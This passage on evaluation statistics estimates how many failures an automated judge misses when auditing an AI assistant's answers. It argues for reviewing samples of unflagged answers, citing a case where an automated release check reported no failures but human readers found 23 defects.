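The estimate of missed failures is rough because it rests on six answers. The Wilson interval for 6 out of 300 is 0.9% to 4.3%, or about 40 to 190 missed failures, so the judge might have caught anywhere from about half of the failures to more than four fifths. The overall failure rate is 5.8%, plus or minus about 1.6 percentage points. About four fifths of the variance comes from the unflagged group, so any extra review time is best spent on unflagged answers.

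Reviewing 500 random answers without a judge would give a margin of about 2 points, so the judge improves the estimate only modestly. It helps much more with finding failures to study, since a random sample would contain about 29, compared with the 86 found here. The six failures that the judge missed are especially worth studying because they show which errors its instructions don't cover.

Reviewing a sample of unflagged answers also works when a judge flags nothing. In one batch of 100 conversations with the food-ordering assistant, the automated check that approved releases reported no failures, while people who read the transcripts confirmed 23 defects. *Catching One in Five* notes that the usual correction for sensitivity and specificity is useless when the reported rate is zero, because there is nothing to correct.
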